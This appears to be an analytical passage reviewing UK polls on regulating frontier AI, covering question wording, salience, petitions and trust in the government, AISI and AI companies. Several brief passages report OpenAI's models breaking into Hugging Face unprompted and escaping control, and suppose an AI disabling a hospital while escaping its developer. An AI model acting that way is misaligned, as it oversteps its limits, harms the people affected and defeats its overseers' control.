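The views of people who would lose something are more informative. King's surveyed 1,000 university students, 43% of whom agreed that AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the general public. Even so, 63% of the students chose close regulation, as did 66% of 506 senior decision-makers in British businesses, almost all of which already used AI. In YouGov's study, Spain was among the countries most positive about AI, and 73% there preferred regulation. Dislike of AI therefore can't be the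 only reason most people favour regulation.

### When the price is more concrete

The business decision-makers were less supportive of a policy their own firms might have to pay for. King's asked about a tax on firms that replace staff with AI, which would fund retraining but might slow adoption. The decision-makers favoured the tax by only 49% to 43%, compared with 66% to 29% for regulating AI companies. The general public, most of whom would not pay the tax, supported it by 53% to 21%. The two policies differ, but the decision-makers' weaker support for the tax is unsurprising, because regulating "AI companies" sounds like a cost that others will bear.

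None of these polls asked whether people would accept a personal cost from regulating AI companies, such as higher software prices. The closest question in the King's survey asked them to choose between protecting jobs and working conditions at the expense of economic growth and encouraging businesses to adopt AI at the expense of some jobs. Protecting jobs and conditions was favoured by 53%, and encouraging adoption by 22%. The 53% is 13 points lower than support for regulating AI companies. People may worry more about weaker growth than about slower innovation, but the two questions also offered different benefits, since one was about protecting jobs and the other about regulating AI companies.

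Diffusion.Au presents its survey as a test of whether people would choose safety over economic opportunity. Respondents saw six pairs of statements, and in each pair more chose the protective statement than the alternative. YouGov collected the answers between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The effective base was 2,774 because people who declined to give their ethnicity or education received a weight of zero.

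The pair closest to a frontier law was about independent oversight. Diffusion.Au summarises it as a choice between trusting leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving government the power to "investigate, audit, and halt risky AI systems". Seventy-eight per cent preferred government powers (44% strongly), 10% would trust the companies (2% strongly), and 11% were not sure. This is probably the same 78% that Diffusion.Au elsewhere describes as support for "real powers" for AISI "or similar".

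As summarised, neither statement mentions money, growth or delay. Respondents chose between two ways of supervising AI, so the result can't show whether they would still support the stricter one if it required more money, slowed growth or caused delays. Very few preferred the voluntary system to a government with legal powers. But people who would rather rely on existing regulators than create a new power over AI models had no option that matched their view.

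The other five pairs covered copyright, dependence on American technology, children's use of AI, digital identity and NHS data. The copyright pair did include an economic argument, that AI companies needed lawful access to copyrighted work to keep Britain competitive. People still preferred the statement that creators should give permission and receive payment, by 70% to 17%.

The closest result was on NHS data, where 41% chose to let the NHS share anonymised records with trusted researchers and companies to develop treatments, and 48% opposed sharing them with private companies. The first option offered a benefit that people can easily picture. A frontier law would probably lose a good deal of support if a question said it would delay a new treatment.

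### The industry's question

By contrast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, reports in *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) that a majority in a poll it commissioned would be concerned if the UK regulated AI more than other countries, potentially slowing innovation and leading companies, talent or investment to go elsewhere. The association's press release of 9 February gives no percentage for this finding.

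| Poll | Price named for stricter regulation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, September and December 2025 (English and colleagues) | Slower development of AI | 78% for regulation, 8% for free development |
| Diffusion.Au, December 2025 | None | 78% for government powers, 10% for trusting companies |
| Freshwater Strategy for CCIA, February 2026 | Slower innovation, and companies, talent or investment leaving | A majority "concerning" |
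| Opinium for King's College London, April 2026 | Slower development and innovation | 66% for close regulation, 13% for free development |

The Freshwater question, as CCIA describes it, lists the possible harms of regulation but none of the benefits. It also doesn't measure whether people would reject regulation because of those harms. People can be concerned about the harms and still want regulation. If more than half of people were concerned and 66% wanted close regulation, at least 16% (50 + 66 − 100) held both views, assuming opinion didn't change between February and April.

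Unlike the King's and YouGov questions, CCIA's includes a comparison with other countries. If every country regulates AI, development slows for everyone, but if only Britain does, a company can move to Paris or San Francisco, and Britain loses the jobs without making the world's AI much safer. Ministers worry about that outcome most.

Other polls that set safety against Britain's position in the world have also had closer results. ITIF reports that UK adults in 2024 were divided between prioritising British technological leadership and prioritising responsible development. In September 2026, 53% of Britons told Public First they would accept falling behind in the technology race for the sake of safety, well below the 78% who told YouGov they would accept slower AI. Different companies asked these questions at different times, so the gap is only suggestive.

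Britons seem less worried about the diplomatic consequences. English and colleagues report that 75% wanted the government to enforce regulations on Big Tech even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, while 9% preferred a lighter touch to improve relations with him. They point out that Trump's unpopularity probably contributed, and some respondents may have counted annoying him as a benefit. A question about losing early access to American models would have been a harder test of support.

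### What the commissioners wanted

CCIA wanted the government to relax copyright rules so that companies could train AI on online material in Britain. Matthew Sinclair, who runs its London office, used the poll to argue that ministers had no reason to hesitate. The finding on stricter regulation helps his case because it makes the lack of reform look like a national disadvantage. Respondents may have been thinking about data protection or copyright, and the question was not designed to test views on AISI's powers.

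The copyright results show how much the choice of question can matter. CCIA reports that support for letting AI models learn from "publicly available online content" exceeded opposition by 14 points. Two months earlier, Diffusion.Au's respondents chose permission and payment for creators by a margin of 53 points. The two questions cover much of the same material, since a newspaper article can be both publicly available and under copyright. But "publicly available" makes the material sound free to use, while "creators" and "compensated" remind people that somebody made it for a living.

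CCIA also found that 69% of people who used AI assistants worried about being at a disadvantage without them. Freshwater Strategy (2026) reports this as "a majority of voters", but only 68% of voters used the assistants, so the worried users are about 47% of all voters (0.69 × 0.68). Losing an AI assistant altogether is also a much bigger loss than waiting for a new model to pass a test.

Diffusion.Au also has an aim, as it advises campaigners, funders and politicians on building support for enforceable rules and writes that advocates "need the public to back strong rules that protect them". Its paired statements reduce acquiescence bias, as it says, but their wording can still favour one side. The word "trusted" prompts people to consider whether they trust technology companies, and few would want a "risky" system to keep running.

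King's and YouGov had less obvious reasons to want a particular answer. King's is a university that plans to repeat its survey, and YouGov was publishing research under its own name. Both found much the same majority as Diffusion.Au, so campaigning is unlikely to have produced it. Neither tested the trade-off that CCIA raised, so their results don't show whether support would survive it.

### Where AI ranks among people's concerns

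A person can sincerely support a law but rarely think about it. Pollsters measure an issue's salience, meaning its importance relative to other issues, by asking people what matters most to them or to the country.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a random sample of adults in Great Britain which issues are important, and lets them choose as many as they like. In June 2026, 88% of its 3,510 respondents chose the cost of living, 78% the NHS and 70% the economy. More than half also chose each of crime, immigration, employment, climate change and housing. The ONS bulletin names these eight issues but not AI. This is only weak evidence that people don't consider AI important, because they can choose only from the options on the list.

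When Diffusion.Au asked people which issues mattered most, AI was in the "low single digits". The cost of living led with 29%, followed by immigration (23%), the NHS (17%) and jobs (11%). These four add up to 80%, so respondents probably had to choose just one issue. If so, the AI figure leaves out people who thought AI was important but not the top issue.

In ControlAI's October 2023 poll, most Conservative and Labour voters called AI an important issue for public policy, but they didn't have to rank it against other issues, such as hospital waiting lists. Even among threats to human survival, AI was not a top concern in the summer of 2025. When YouGov asked people in nine countries to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, an average of 13% included AI or robots, compared with 14% for the bees dying out.

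Diffusion.Au argues that its own low figure is misleading because people encounter AI through the issues they do care about. Someone who blames an algorithm for an expensive insurance policy or a rejected job application may list the problem as the cost of living or jobs. This is plausible for employment, since 69% of the public in the King's survey were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses. But these concerns support a broad AI law much more than a frontier bill, because testing whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons would not affect the price of insurance.

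### Votes and petitions

Diffusion.Au also makes the strongest claim about votes, that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". Only around 44% of respondents who said they had voted Labour in 2024 would do so again, and those leaving were markedly more concerned about AI than those staying. Diffusion.Au acknowledges that AI is not the only reason they are leaving.

Diffusion.Au's evidence doesn't show that AI is a reason voters left Labour. People who have lost faith in the government may well be gloomier about many things, including AI. It also found that concern about AI was broadly similar across the country, although Labour's lost support went mostly to Reform UK in some regions and to the Greens in others. Hardly any respondents named AI as their main issue. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could follow the same voters over time and see whether those who became worried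 about it were more likely to change party.

Agreement among voters can also make an issue less useful to politicians. NatCen has said that support for regulation holds across the political spectrum, and Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, examine how political orientation shapes attitudes to AI. If supporters of every party want regulation and no party makes a convincing offer, voters have no reason to switch parties over it. Diffusion.Au sees an opportunity for the first party to make such an offer.

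A large majority in favour of a frontier AI law might put little electoral pressure on the government. Suppose, hypothetically, that 78% of voters want the law, but only 3% of all voters would change their vote over it, and a third of that 3% currently support the governing party. The party would risk losing 1% of all votes. If those votes all went to its main rival, the gap between the two would move by two percentage points, which would matter only in very close seats. The law would also take up parliamentary time that the government could use for the NHS, and the companies it covered would lobby over its clauses.

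Supporters of regulation may exert pressure in other ways. Among the roughly 20% of adults whom Diffusion.Au calls "Alarmed Populists", nearly all of whom were worried about AI, 57% had signed a petition in the past year. Among the 16% it calls "Market Optimists", who were the most excited about AI, 45% had taken no political action. But those petitions could have been about any issue.

Two petitions on the UK Parliament's website dealt directly with advanced AI. *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* asked for AISI to have legal authority to evaluate models before release and block those that pose a threat. It had nine signatures at one count while it was still open. Simon Guy Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* asked the government to pursue an international ban and a safe path for developing advanced AI. It had 63 signatures at an early count and was due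 to close on 20 September 2026.

Neither count is final, but both were far below the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response, let alone the 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate. If ControlAI's figure of 74% support for making AISI a regulator is accurate, tens of millions of adults would favour something close to what the first petition requested. Most of them had almost certainly never heard of it. A low count mainly shows that nobody had promoted the petition successfully, and it would be unfair to treat everyone who did not sign as an opponent. But a minister can easily put off acting on the views of people who have not signed, written or threatened to change their vote.

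### Whether an incident could change the priorities

Priorities can change quickly, which is the best reply to the argument from salience. In the ONS series, the share of adults who considered employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Concern about AI could rise in the same way if AI caused a disaster, and politicians would then find that most voters already wanted regulation.

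ONS finished its June fieldwork before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Diffusion.Au had finished its survey in December, so their low readings may be out of date. Andy Burnham's government gave AI more attention that autumn, which is consistent with incidents influencing ministers, though Burnham was also responding to warnings from AISI. The government's increased attention doesn't show that AI had become a higher priority for voters.

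ONS found that the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026, while the undecided share fell from 10% to 5%. ONS slightly changed its definition of AI between those surveys, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of this size. People who already see AI as risky might react more strongly to an accident, even if they had given the subject little priority before.

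The kind of incident would probably affect which law people demanded. A wave of fake videos before an election would strengthen the case for rules on AI products, while an AI that disabled a hospital as it escaped its developer's control would strengthen the case for powers over frontier models. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to the second kind, but it didn't interrupt most people's lives. Diffusion.Au tested five messages about AI in December 2025. The one on existential risk was among those that performed poorly, apparently because the danger felt speculative, though that message might do better now.

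Waiting for public pressure is also risky for ministers who want moderate rules. Diffusion.Au warns that if its Alarmed Populists never get protection, they could move from wanting AI regulated to wanting it banned. This forecast comes from an organisation that favours regulation, but a government drafting a law in the week after a disaster would have less time to keep it narrow.

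## Whether people think the government can oversee AI laboratories

A frontier AI law would give new powers to a government that many Britons don't trust to handle AI. Polls on that distrust often merge several opinions. Someone who wants the state to regulate AI may still suspect ministers of favouring technology companies, doubt that officials understand the technology, or expect that no law will ever pass.

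Pollsters have often asked Britons whether they want AI regulated, and English and colleagues found that 78% do, even if regulation slows AI down. Pollsters have asked much less often whether people think the government is able to regulate it. No British pollster appears to have published a question on whether the government, or AISI in particular, has the expertise to oversee frontier AI laboratories. The nearest questions are about AI as a whole, emerging technologies or the handling of data.

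### Ability and expertise

The closest poll question is YouGov's *How much confidence do you have, if any* (2023), put to 2,805 adults in Great Britain on 26 October 2023, a week before AISI's launch. It measured confidence "in the ability of current and future UK governments to effectively regulate" AI, and it covered AI's development, which is what the laboratories do, as well as its use.

Few people were confident in governments' ability to regulate AI, and neither party loyalty nor pessimism about AI explains much of the result. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week of the Bletchley summit, 17% of Conservative voters were confident, although their party was in office, as were 13% of Labour voters. Even among the people most optimistic about AI, 58% lacked confidence.

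Three later polls asked similar questions. UKTN's *Majority of Brits don't trust the government to regulate AI* (2024) reports a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, on how well regulators understand new technology. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people by telephone about their trust in their own country to regulate AI. UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* gives the results of Diffusion.Au's December 2025 survey, which asked about the government's ability to control AI.

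| Poll | What people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, October 2023 | Ability of current and future UK governments to regulate AI effectively | 14% confident |
| Edelman (UKTN), published January 2024 | Whether "government regulators lack adequate understanding of emerging technologies" | 66% think they do |
| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | Their country's regulation of AI | 57% have a lot of trust or some, 30% not much or none, 13% not sure |
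| UK Compass, December 2025 | The UK government's ability to control AI | 18% trust it, 80% don't (48% "not at all") |

Pew's 57% is far above the other results, and a change of opinion probably doesn't explain the gap. Confidence would have had to quadruple between October 2023 and early 2025, then fall by two-thirds before the end of the year. The wording probably matters more. Pew asked about the country, and someone who distrusts ministers may still trust British courts, civil servants and regulators. Pew also asked about regulating AI, which is a more modest task than controlling it. People also sometimes give more favourable answers to a telephone interviewer than they would online.

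Pew also found that 56% of British respondents trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 37% trusted the United States. Most leading developers are American, so if Britain leaves binding rules to the United States, it relies on a government that fewer Britons trust to regulate AI than trust their own.

Only the Edelman question is about regulators' knowledge, and the UK's 66% was the highest figure of the 28 countries surveyed. UKTN's headline presents this as a finding about AI, though "emerging technologies" could include gene editing or driverless cars. The statement was also worded negatively, so acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, would have raised the figure. AISI was less than three months old when the results came out, and its job is partly to give the government the understanding that respondents thought regulators lacked. The result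 is therefore weak evidence of how people would rate AISI now.

### Suspicion of motives

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked more directly about motives when it polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. Parker reports that 84% were concerned that ministers would favour technology companies over the public in regulating AI. Respondents could have had this concern without believing that ministers were already favouring companies, for example if they worried that ministers would give in to lobbying later.

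UK Compass argues that people think the government is competent enough to act but fear that industry has too much influence over it. The evidence for this comes mostly from focus groups. Rory, an NHS clinician, said that the technology industry had written Labour's position on AI. Nita, a civil servant, complained that people from the frontier laboratories filled the government's advisory bodies.

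Five focus groups can show how some people reason but not how many others agree, and a civil servant knows far more about advisory bodies than most voters do. The survey doesn't support the claim about competence either, because its question was about the government's *ability*, in which 48% had no trust at all. Those respondents may have thought that ministers were incompetent, that lobbyists dictated their decisions, or that nobody could control AI.

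These doubts call for different remedies. In UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*, Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute argues that the government's promise to fund more AI expertise for regulators should build public trust. The extra expertise might reassure people who think officials don't understand AI, but it could make people like Nita more suspicious, because many of the experts a regulator would want to hire have worked for the companies it would oversee.

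The polls provide even less evidence about whether people expect the government to act. UK Compass says the public fears the government will not deliver, but this is an interpretation of the same question about ability. Pollsters could ask directly whether people expect Parliament to pass a frontier AI law before the next general election. Someone could answer no and still think AISI would make an excellent regulator.

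### The government as a user of AI

The accountancy and consulting firm EY surveyed 1,000 UK consumers for *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) and found that 41% trusted governments to manage AI-related data effectively, compared with 43% who trusted companies. The two-point gap could easily be chance in a sample of that size, and the question was about managing data rather than overseeing AI laboratories.

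Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports a similar figure from Opinium's survey of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. In the same survey, 41% thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. These answers concern the public sector's own use of AI, and people who distrust a council's chatbot, for example, may have no view on whether AISI's researchers could detect that a model was hiding its abilities.

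Small changes of subject make a big difference here too. DSIT, AISI's parent ministry, found in its 2025/26 survey that 77% of adults were comfortable with how the government used the data it collected to make better decisions and deliver services. Unlike EY's question, DSIT's mentioned a benefit, which may explain much of the gap between 77% and 41%. Neither figure is a good guide to how people would feel about AISI inspecting an AI laboratory.

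### Trust in AI companies

Distrust of the government is a weaker argument against a law if people trust the companies even less. Perrigo reports that in ControlAI's January 2025 poll, 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. Respondents had an obvious reason for suspicion, since the executives would be discussing rules for their own companies. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late 2025 poll, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies, including social media companies, to act in the public interest.

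TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 64% for social media companies, 52% for arms manufacturers and 50% for "Big Tech". The figure for AI companies was 76% among people who had never used AI and 34% among daily users.

An unfavourable opinion can come from worry about jobs or electricity use, so the 59% doesn't measure distrust of the laboratories' safety work. Ipsos's finding that 37% of Britons trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data doesn't measure it either, because those companies include banks and shops.

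YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have* (2026), a question from 25 September, is much closer to the subject of a frontier law. YouGov asked about people's confidence in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and to prevent anyone from using them to hack confidential data. OpenAI failed at the first task when its models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The second involves stopping people such as a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with an attack. Respondents who had confidence in companies to do one but not the other could not answer accurately.

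People who lack confidence in the companies don't necessarily have more confidence in the government. In autumn 2023, 18% told YouGov that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 14% had confidence in governments. But when Diffusion.Au made people choose between the two, a large majority preferred government powers, and many of them must have seen the government as the less bad option.

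### Two conclusions from the same doubt

Doubts about officials' competence could weaken support for giving AISI legal powers. People who think officials don't understand AI may expect AISI to approve a dangerous model because the developer's engineers out-argued its staff, or to block a harmless one out of caution. They might want AISI to keep giving advice but not to have the final say. Some of those who supported compulsory testing by AISI in January 2025, but were not among the 74% who supported making it a regulator, may have thought this way.

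The same doubts could also increase demand for an independent, expert body. Chioma, a policy researcher in one of Diffusion.Au's focus groups, said that giving up on rules because of distrust in government "would be surrender". She argued that only government can make rules, so people have to demand that it become capable of making them.

The survey figures fit Chioma's argument better. In UK Compass, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI and 78% wanted it to have powers over risky systems, so at least 58% of respondents (80 + 78 − 100) held both views. In the Ada Lovelace poll, 84% were concerned that ministers would put the technology sector first and 89% thought independent regulation important, so at least 73% gave both answers. Most people who distrust the government on AI evidently don't think it should stay out of regulating AI.

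Groups that trusted the government less on AI were more likely to want regulation. Diffusion.Au found that only 3% of its "Alarmed Populists" and 10% of its "Pragmatic Sceptics", a well-educated group of heavy AI users, trusted the government to control AI. At least 94% of each group wanted stronger laws, compared with 85% of all respondents. White British people were less likely than people from ethnic minorities to trust the government on AI (16% compared with 31%) and more likely to want strong regulation (86% compared with 79%).

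This doesn't prove that distrust creates demand for regulation, because worry about AI could cause both. A worried person may want strict rules and also doubt that anyone will enforce them. Pew Research Center found that 47% of people in Britain who were mainly concerned about AI trusted the country to regulate it, compared with 67% of those who were mainly excited. *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) reports a similar pattern in an Ipsos poll of 30 countries, where attitudes to AI appeared to correlate with trust in governments to regulate it.

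The overlaps also don't show which body people want. Diffusion.Au asked about powers for "government", while the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about independent regulation. AISI is part of a ministry, so people who suspect ministers' motives may prefer the Commons business committee's proposal for a separate regulator over ControlAI's plan to make AISI the regulator. People who only doubt officials' knowledge have less reason to object to AISI, because the government's technical experts already work there. DSIT found that 73% of adults wanted scientists to take an active role in informing policy debates, but this is equally consistent with AISI remaining an adviser or becoming a regulator.

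### Awareness of AISI, and a better question

Public opinion of AISI also depends on whether people know it exists. No published British poll seems to have measured this. The nearest figure comes from Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), which found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute. Britain's institute is older and may be better known, though it changed its name in 2025 and deals mainly with companies and ministers.

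If awareness in Britain is anywhere near as low, most people who answer a question about AISI are reacting to its name and the pollster's description. Some will associate it with a government they distrust, while others may find the words "Security Institute" reassuring. A pollster could measure awareness by asking people which bodies they had heard of and including an invented institute to identify those who claim to recognise everything.

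It would be difficult to compare people who have heard of AISI with people who haven't. If 9% of a sample of 2,344 had heard of it, that would be about 211 people, with a margin of error of nearly seven points. They would also probably be more interested in AI or politics, so any difference in their answers might have nothing to do with having heard of AISI.

An experiment would work better. A random half of the sample would first read a short factual description of AISI's technical staff and the tests they run. Everyone would then choose between legal powers for AISI, a new independent regulator, and no new powers. They would also rate AISI's expertise, so that the pollster could check whether the description changed those ratings.

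Suppose that, excluding the undecided, people who weren't shown the description split 40% for AISI, 35% for a new regulator and 25% for no new powers, while 50% of those who were shown it chose AISI. If the share choosing no new powers was 15% in the second group, doubts about competence had been weakening support for regulation. If the share choosing a new regulator was 25%, the doubts had been increasing demand for a separate expert body. With 1,172 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. A second experiment could describe AISI's safeguards against company influence to show how much of the distrust was about motives.
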